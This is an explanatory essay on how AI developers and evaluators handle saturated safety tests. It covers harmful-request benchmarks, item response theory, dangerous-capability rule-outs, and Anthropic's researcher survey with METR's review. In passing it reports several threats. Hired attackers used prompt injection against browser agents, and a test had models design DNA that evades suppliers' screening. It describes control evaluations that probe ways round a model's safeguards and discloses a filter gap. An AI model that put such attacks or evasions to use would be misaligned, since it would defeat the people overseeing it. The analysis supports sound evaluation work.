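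Anthropic ran two tests on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as a coding agent without the extra safeguards used in the finished product. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security work most often but refused malicious requests least often, so either result alone would have been misleading.

### New topics, longer conversations and hired attackers

Adding a topic to a test can reveal more of the difference between systems than rewording the old topics. On the updated test of harmful requests, Mythos Preview gave a harmless response 97.84 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 99.27 per cent of the time. Anthropic attributes almost all of the difference to a newly added topic, illegal and controlled substances, on which Mythos Preview responded inappropriately more than 25 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5 per cent.

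Arithmetic supports this explanation. The updated test seems to have had about 16 topics. If they carried equal weight, an extra 20 points of failure in one topic would lower the total by about 1.25 points, which is most of the 1.43-point gap. The two models scored almost the same on the harder set, at 99.14 and 99.19 per cent, but that set had no questions on the new topic, drugs, so it could not have revealed the fault that appeared on the supposedly easier test.

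The overall score also made the fault look less serious than it was. A reader who saw 97.84 per cent might think the model was slightly worse at everything, when it was failing more than a quarter of the time on one topic. Evaluators should report results by topic as well as the average. The new topic was still useful in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

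Longer conversations can reveal differences between models that look the same after one reply. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview all gave harmless responses more than 99 per cent of the time, with no clear difference between them. Anthropic then tested whole conversations, using new graders that looked for problems such as a delay in suggesting a crisis line. Opus 4.6 responded appropriately throughout 64 per cent of the conversations, Sonnet 4.6 76 per cent and Mythos Preview 94 per cent. The margins of error imply that each model was tested on only about 45 conversations, but that was enough to show a significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A test with 70,000 reworded requests had shown barely any difference between the two Opus models.

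Changing the format and the graders makes it harder to compare results over time, so the developer needs to retest the older models, as Anthropic did here. Threats also change, so Anthropic updated its multi-turn test on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new methods of misuse.

Another way to get harder items is to pay people to find them. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had reached near-zero failure rates on an automated test of prompt injection in web browsers. Anthropic had professional attackers target Opus 4.6 in more complicated settings, and when no extra protections were in place, they succeeded at least once in 80.41 per cent of 148 environments. Those items are known to be hard because each successful attack had already worked on a leading model.

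However, this method is unfair to the model that the attackers practised on. When Anthropic tried the same attacks on other models, they worked at least once in 55.41 per cent of environments against Sonnet 4.6, and in only one of the 148 against Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 may look worse than Sonnet 4.6 partly because people designed the attacks to beat it. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's good result has a similar limitation, because the attacks may miss weaknesses that only Mythos Preview has. For a fair comparison, the attackers should spend equal time on each model. The bank could do this with its present chatbot and the proposed replacement, then try every successful attack on both.

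### Choosing items to suit the system

Some tests have enough hard items already, but they are lost among hundreds of easy ones. Educational testers deal with this by using *item response theory*, which estimates how difficult each question is and how able each person is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The common two-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

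Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is the item's *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of success, *p*, rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, *p* is 0.5. With a discrimination of 1, a system whose ability exceeds the item's difficulty by one unit has a 73 per cent chance of success, and a lead of about 4.6 units raises that to 99 per cent. Plotted against ability, *p* forms an S-shaped curve that is steeper when *a* is larger.

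The same theory measures how much an item contributes to an estimate of ability. The quantity is called *Fisher information*, and for this curve it is

$$I = a^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

An item that the system has an even chance of solving provides 0.25*a*² of information about its ability, where *a* is the item's discrimination. An item it has a 99 per cent chance of solving provides 0.0099*a*², about a twenty-fifth as much. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. If *a* is 1, 100 well-matched items give a standard error of 0.2, while 100 items at 99 per cent give 1.0. Matching the 100 well-matched items would take about 2,525 of the easy ones. An easy item could provide as much information as a well-matched one only if its discrimination were about five times as high.

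In educational testing, a computer can use the difficulty and discrimination of questions to choose each one according to the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to AI models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used published results from 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). To test a new model, they repeatedly gave it the most informative item for its estimated ability and updated the estimate, stopping after a fixed number of items.

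They tried this on six models, at between 61 and 94 points in each model's training. The table compares it with the usual shortcut of measuring accuracy on a random selection of items. The ranking error is the average number of places by which a model's rank differed from its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Variation is how much the result fluctuated from one point in training to the next.

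| Items used | Ranking error, random items | Ranking error, adaptive | Variation, random items | Variation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

With ten items, the adaptive method roughly halved the ranking error. With 500 items, its ranking was only slightly better, but it still halved the variation. Most of the improvement in ranking came from replacing plain accuracy with an ability estimate, even when the items were chosen at random, while choosing items adaptively accounted for most of the reduction in variation.

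The method also kept a test useful after scores on it had levelled off. During the last 30 per cent of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stopped improving consistently, but its ability as estimated from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising to the end. Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items, because an item with a wrong answer key usually has low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets.

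Adaptive selection can't help once a system solves the hardest items in the collection. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, if no earlier model solved an item, we can tell that it is very hard but not how hard. A new model that is better than all of them will soon be given only such items, and the method can't rank these by difficulty until someone adds results from stronger models. Their experiments also used models that were still being trained, most of them quite small, so the gains may differ for the strongest models.

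Adaptive testing has further problems when the test is about safety. The evaluator of the bank's chatbot wants to know how often it helps with fraud, but an adaptive test concentrates on unusual items, so the share the chatbot gets right doesn't estimate that rate. An item may also fail to separate strong models from weak ones because it detects a rare fault. If only two of 102 earlier models gave way to polite requests, and both were otherwise excellent, the adaptive test would seldom select those requests, even though they are the items the bank needs most.

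The formula also places every system on a single scale, so a more able system should, apart from chance, do better on every set of items. That was not true of Anthropic's harmless requests, where Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 on one set and lost badly on the other. One number can't describe both how a model treats plain questions and how it treats long justifications. Hofmann and colleagues tried versions with several kinds of ability, but these worked less well on their benchmarks. An evaluator with a mixed safety test would do better to divide it by type of fault and report each part separately.

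### Reading the transcripts of solved items

Two systems can get the same score on a problem even if one solves it directly and the other makes several mistakes before a lucky guess. The difference appears in the *transcript*, the record of what each system did. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examined whether such differences could predict how well a model would do on harder problems.

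The researchers recreated saturation from past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and tried to predict the ability of the models in each group from those in the previous group. An item counted as saturated if the three best earlier models had all solved it. The researchers then looked only at the new models' correct transcripts on those items, so they could not infer ability from the number of right answers. They measured the models' true ability separately, by applying item response theory to the remaining, harder items. The main experiment covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

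They tried four ways of using the transcripts. The first measured simple features, such as length, and the second turned the text into numerical summaries. In the third, an AI judge scored each transcript, and in the fourth, the judge compared two transcripts at a time. All four used the earlier models, whose abilities were known, to convert the results into a prediction.

Comparing pairs worked best, with an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that had no transcripts. The other three methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was reliably better than the baseline. People often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to mark each out of 100, and the same may be true of the AI judges.

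The 5.3-fold figure overstates the improvement because it compares squared errors, and squaring exaggerates large ones. In ordinary units, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it predicted that every new model would be only as able as the average earlier one. New models are usually better than old ones, so a baseline that allowed for half a year's progress would be harder to beat.

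The benefit varied by subject. In coding, the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and mathematics were not statistically significant. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science, which is a practical problem because companies often keep their models' reasoning private. But even with every model's reasoning hidden, the judge beat the baseline on coding for all six commercial models tested.

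The method failed badly on the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers set the test in early 2025, when the earlier models available for comparison did not reason in this way. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated the ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On items with a discrimination of 1, a model predicted to solve half of the harder problems would actually have solved about 90 to 95 per cent of them. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts cut the error to 3.37, but the difference was not statistically significant.

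The method gave false reassurance when a new kind of model was much more able than the last, which is when an evaluator would most want a warning. In later periods, the judge did not get worse as the gap between new and earlier models grew, so the failure seems to come from a change in how models work, not from progress alone. Reading transcripts takes few resources and can draw more information from an old test while someone builds a harder one. Before relying on this method for a new kind of model, the evaluator should check some of its predictions on problems the model has not yet mastered.

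### When the easy standard is the right one

Making these tests harder may seem misplaced. Driving examiners still ask about red lights even though nearly every candidate knows the answer, and they don't switch to a question about racing corners to spread out the marks. If every new chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb, perhaps evaluators should welcome the result and work on something else.

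Many tests that nearly every system passes don't need to be made harder. A buyer who needs a chatbot to refuse openly harmful requests has no use for a test that separates the best chatbot at this from the second best. Harder items can also measure the wrong thing. If an evaluator keeps disguising a harmful request until half the models answer it, the final version may be one that a sensible person would answer too. Models that refuse it would then get credit for being unhelpful.

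But how high a standard should be is a separate question from how well a test detects systems that fall below it. The bank could keep a modest standard, that the chatbot must not help with ordinary fraud, and still need better test items, because the old requests were blunter than those of real fraudsters, who are polite. The people who set the smoke alarm standard added foam fires for a similar reason. Spreading out the manufacturers' scores would have been a poor reason to add them.

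An evaluator can therefore ask what decision a harder item would change. The requests about illegal substances met this criterion because they revealed something Anthropic said it wanted to improve, but the 0.10-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not, at least by Anthropic's own reading of the replies. If failures must be extremely rare, the evaluator may need many more ordinary requests rather than harder ones.

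### Retiring a test

A test can be retired when neither a pass nor a failure would change what anyone does. This may be because developers have trained on the items, because so many answer keys are wrong that the test isn't worth repairing, or because a better test covers the same fault. A high pass rate alone is not enough reason to retire a test, since one that is easy to run may still catch a later system that has the fault.

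A developer can partially retire a test by no longer citing it as evidence that a new model is safe, while still running it during training. This is sensible if failures are still informative even though passes are not. Wrong answer keys make failures unreliable too, so the developer should first repair or drop any items that have them.

A developer should give its reasons for retiring a test before it knows how its new model scored. If it finds the problem only afterwards, it should publish that score along with the reasons.

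The evaluator should also run both the old test and its replacement for at least one round. Suppose the bank's present chatbot scores 99 on the old test and 88 on the new one, and the next version scores 91 on the new one. Customers who saw only the 99 and the 91 would think the chatbot had got worse. If they also saw the 88, they could tell that it had probably improved. The evaluator should keep the old items and grading instructions so that somebody can rerun the old test if a fault that seemed to be gone reappears in a later version.

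## When a low score is the reassuring result: tests for dangerous capabilities

When nearly every chatbot passes a refusal test, the developer can keep using the test to catch later failures and write a harder one. Saturation is harder to deal with on a dangerous-capability test, where a low score is the pass. If every new model scores high, the developer loses a reason to think its model is safe but doesn't learn that it is dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written as models were beginning to master such tests, used the term "safety-through-incompetence" for the reasoning that a low score shows a model is safe. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that AI companies implicitly relied on this reasoning. If a model couldn't do well on a biology quiz, they assumed it couldn't help anyone build a biological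 weapon.

### The logic of a rule-out

To rule out a dangerous capability, evaluators choose an easier task that any model capable of the dangerous one should also manage. If the model fails the easier task, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous one either. For example, Anthropic used puzzles about breaking into insecure software, because a model without those skills is unlikely to carry out a cyberattack alone or to help experts much.

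Failing an easy test can rule out a dangerous ability, but passing it doesn't show that a model has that ability. Someone who can't boil an egg can't run a restaurant kitchen, but most people who can boil an egg couldn't run one either. So Anthropic treats a score above the threshold on a rule-out test as a sign that the test is no longer useful for ruling the ability out. To show that a model has the ability, it uses *rule-in* tests, which usually set a higher bar and require reliable success.

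The table shows how the evidential value of each result changes. "Able" systems have the dangerous ability and "unable" ones don't. The percentages are invented, and the last two columns give likelihood ratios.

| State of the test | Able systems that score high | Unable systems that score high | Low score, as evidence of "unable" | High score, as evidence of "able" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and unable systems are weak | 95% | 2% | 20 | 48 |
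| Broken, and unable systems are weak | 3% | 2% | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| Works, and unable systems are better | 95% | 50% | 10 | 1.9 |
| Works, and unable systems are strong | 95% | 90% | 2 | 1.06 |

In the first two rows, 98 per cent of systems that lack the capability score low. If no system has the capability yet, a working test and a broken one give the same results, even though a low score on the working test is strong evidence that a system lacks the capability and a low score on the broken one is almost no evidence. In the last row, nearly every system scores high, so a high score barely changes the odds. A low score would still be some evidence, but few systems get one.

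An evaluator can delay reaching the last row by choosing a harder task, but this weakens the argument. Any competent programmer can fix a simple bug, so a model that can't is clearly not a competent programmer. Models soon learn to fix simple bugs, though, and take longer to learn tasks that only some good programmers can do. Failing one of those harder tasks shows much less. On a sample of "creative biology" questions that Anthropic uses, people with PhDs in biology scored only 14 per cent, so a model with the same score might know as much as they do. Anthropic says it is unclear where to set a threshold on this test, and doesn't treat it as a strong rule-out.

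### Low scores from tests that don't work

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimates that making the code 200 times faster represents about eight hours of human work, and 300 times faster about 40 hours. With Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), Claude Opus 4.6 made the code at most 190 times faster. With an experimental scaffold, it made the code 427 times faster. By Anthropic's estimates, changing the scaffold raised the model's result from the equivalent of just under eight hours of human work to more than 40.

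An evaluator who had set the threshold at 300 and tried only the standard scaffold would have reported a falsely reassuring score. Anthropic's threshold was 100, which the model exceeded with both scaffolds, but nobody knows how it would have scored with a third.

Anthropic takes several precautions against weak elicitation. It tests versions of the model without safeguards, so that refusals don't lower the score, and it rewrites prompts after studying failures. It also ran each automated research test 30 times and usually reported the best result. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten would fail all 30 about 4 per cent of the time, if the runs are independent. On a dangerous-capability test, the best attempt is the most worrying one, so reporting it makes a reassuring result harder to get, whereas reporting only the best attempt on a refusal test makes a model look safer than it is.

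A broken task can also produce a low score. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the 45 valid problems from SWE-bench Verified that would take a person more than an hour. The model solved 21.24 on average, just short of the 22.5 that marked one of Anthropic's lower thresholds for autonomy. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that many of the problems models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. If two of the problems Opus 4.6 kept failing had such tests, correct scoring would have put it over the threshold. The result mattered little because Anthropic already applied the safeguards tied to that level, but the error would have made the model look less capable than it was.

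An evaluator can check a test for a dangerous capability before any AI system has that capability by giving the test to people who do. If these experts also fail, a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. The evaluator can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises, to check that the test detects the added ability.

### High scores that don't prove danger

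Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93 per cent of single attempts at a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, compared with 79 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 60 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved them all. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests, which could no longer be used to track progress.

Some of these tests were not fully saturated. The model scored 66 per cent on another benchmark, CyberGym, and solved five of seven challenges that involved taking control of remote servers. But Anthropic's staff had seen it do things that the tests didn't capture, including some they had not expected until later. A test can stop being informative before scores reach 100 per cent if it no longer measures the abilities that matter.

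These results did not show that Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe. The challenges are puzzles with known solutions, while real targets usually run more complex software and resist repeated attempts to break in, so an attacker may not get 30 tries. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber abilities, so no score could have settled whether the model was too dangerous. Anthropic responded by adding faster detection of misuse and prioritizing harder tests.

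A dangerous project also needs several abilities at once. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and also evade DNA suppliers' screening. Every model managed one or the other, but none could reliably do both. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time will complete all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, unless someone corrects its mistakes.

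### Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic's hardest decision about Opus 4.6 concerned the model's ability to do AI research. A model that could do this research alone might speed up progress so much that safety work could not keep pace. Anthropic had therefore promised further safeguards for any model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It had built tests to rule out that ability, with thresholds fixed in advance.

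| Task | Threshold | Best result of Opus 4.6 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times | 427 times | Yes |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | No |
| Improve a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | Yes |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times | Yes |
| Train a four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 | Yes |
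| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language (complex tests) | 90% | 65.8% | No |
| Do scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research | 0.6 | 0.612 | Yes |

Strictly, failing one task would be enough for a rule-out if every entry-level researcher could do that task. It is doubtful that all of them could complete the compiler task, which Anthropic estimates would take a person 40 hours. The last test in the table is better suited to a rule-out, because its designers thought that a model unable to do most of the tasks could not meet expectations for the job. Opus 4.6 narrowly crossed that threshold, as Opus 4.5 had with a score of 0.604. Anthropic judged that the tests no longer provided useful evidence for a rule-out.

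The decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. It asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted these last five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

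### A survey that could hardly bring bad news

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, used the survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that argument. METR had access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material.

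The most reassuring answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would have chosen it if they all thought the chance was 1 per cent, and also if they all thought it was 45 per cent. A unanimous "unlikely" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two cases, so it would look reassuring without showing which was true.

Anthropic had not fixed how many people would have to say yes for the model to fail. It broadly expected a model over the threshold to get many yeses across most or all of Anthropic's research areas. Five yeses out of 16 could be read as showing that the model was well short of the threshold, or that nearly a third of the 16 thought it had reached the threshold or almost had.

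Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could reduce the number of yeses but never increase it. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may have misunderstood the question too.

Suppose the model were over the threshold and eight of the 16 had said yes at first. If each had a 50 per cent chance of withdrawing the answer when a colleague queried it, all eight would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, all eight would withdraw 43 per cent of the time, and a final count of zero would be poor evidence that the model was under the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

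Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one, which METR (2026) objected to in the summary of its original review. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one blank. METR dropped this objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced staff's answers. According to its title and opening line, it would help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The table with the key question listed abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the range of answers and about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all. METR's own randomised trials with programmers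 had made it sceptical that they can.

### Anthropic's side, and METR's verdict

Anthropic had good reasons for some of these choices. Several of the five had given answers that seemed to conflict, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help, so it was sensible to ask what they meant. Anthropic had also deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model. As Anthropic explained, heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, though people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

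Anthropic also found that the model had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures rule out the capability more convincingly than the survey does, because they apply the egg-boiling argument to the actual job. METR said that Anthropic's private information about the model's use and its mistakes added meaningful evidence, though not enough.

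Anthropic did not claim to be certain. It called its case that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, and expected that models would probably cross the threshold soon. Crossing it would have required a security standard, which Opus 4.6 already met, and a written case addressing the risks of a model with harmful goals, which Anthropic decided to publish anyway. If the survey was wrong, the mistake would therefore have mattered less than it might seem.

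METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the published evidence inadequate, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a risky field of research.

That second reason is fairly good evidence, because with so many users somebody would probably have noticed. But public experience can show whether a release was safe only after the release, so it can't guide the decision to release. Anthropic had to decide in February, and METR finished its review in the spring.

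METR also questioned what the survey was supposed to rule out. A model could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would have missed this danger.

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and details of how long each person had used the model. These changes would make a worrying result visible, such as a cluster of answers around 30 per cent, but they would not make people better at judging the chance. Anthropic could also follow up a random sample of all the answers, without telling the interviewer which ones were reassuring.

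### Treating the threshold as crossed

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can act as if the model has it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. In a trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points. That is 2.53 times the control group's score, below the preset threshold of 2.8. If the margin is taken at face value, though, the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0. Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger safeguards, and applied them.

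OpenAI has made similar decisions about cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber ability as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and in September it placed Astra at that level.

Whether to add safeguards depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the safeguards work, and leaving out necessary ones is 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones. The developer should then add them whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds about 1 per cent. A survey whose lowest answer is "under 50 per cent" can't show whether the chance is below 1 per cent.

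An unnecessary precaution still burdens legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that its new cyber safeguards might hinder honest security research. In biology, it reduces this burden by exempting vetted customers from its filters, though each exemption also creates an opportunity for misuse. One life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions.

If the precaution was necessary, safety depends on the safeguards. Chan described the new argument to Transformer as "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". Some researchers test this with *control evaluations*, in which they assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards and check whether it could. People play the part of the model and propose ways to get round the safeguards. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic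 disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had relied on those filters after it stopped trying to show that its models lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Harder tests and trials with people

A harder test can let evaluators rule out a dangerous capability again, but perhaps not for long. Transformer gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. Making the test harder than the danger requires is a more serious mistake, because a model can then fail the test and still be able to do harm, and the developer will release it with too few safeguards.

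Trials with human participants measure more directly what people can do with a model's help. In one, Anthropic split 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology into a group that used a model and a group that had only the internet, and gave each person up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. The expert graders didn't broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

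That trial took up to 400 hours of skilled work, but it was small enough that a few unusually good or bad participants could have changed the result. If a trial misses a real benefit to attackers, its realism and the effort behind it will make the false reassurance more convincing.

Conditions also need to stay the same between trials. In another of Anthropic's studies, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The group using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, the group using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6, and the group using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6. Groups with more time would be expected to have fewer failures whichever model they used, so these averages don't show that Opus 4.6, the newest model, was less helpful than Opus 4.5.

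Anthropic had also changed the threshold in that study. It had treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning, but lowered this to 1.8 after consulting experts. Opus 4.6 would have passed under either threshold, and Anthropic disclosed the change. But a future model could now average 3 critical failures without triggering the warning. If the experts were wrong about which mistakes would stop a real attacker, the warning would come too late.

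### Changing the standard

Sometimes a developer has good reason to replace the standard itself. METR had pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing any researcher. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic instead assessed whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic judged that it had not, but with less confidence than before. According to the commentary on the same report, the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated.

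The new standard measures the danger more directly than a quiz or a survey about entry-level jobs, but a developer can measure the pace of progress only after it has happened. If it takes six months of results to show a doubling, the faster research has already been under way for six months. More computing power or more staff could also raise the pace, making AI's contribution hard to isolate. METR had suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and the efficiency of new algorithms.

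Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs that models were getting better at automated research. The August report also described Model 2, an internal system that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Keeping it inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but also means that outsiders won't have months of public use to reassure them, as they did with Opus 4.6. They would have to test the model themselves or examine Anthropic's evidence. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report but had not done so.
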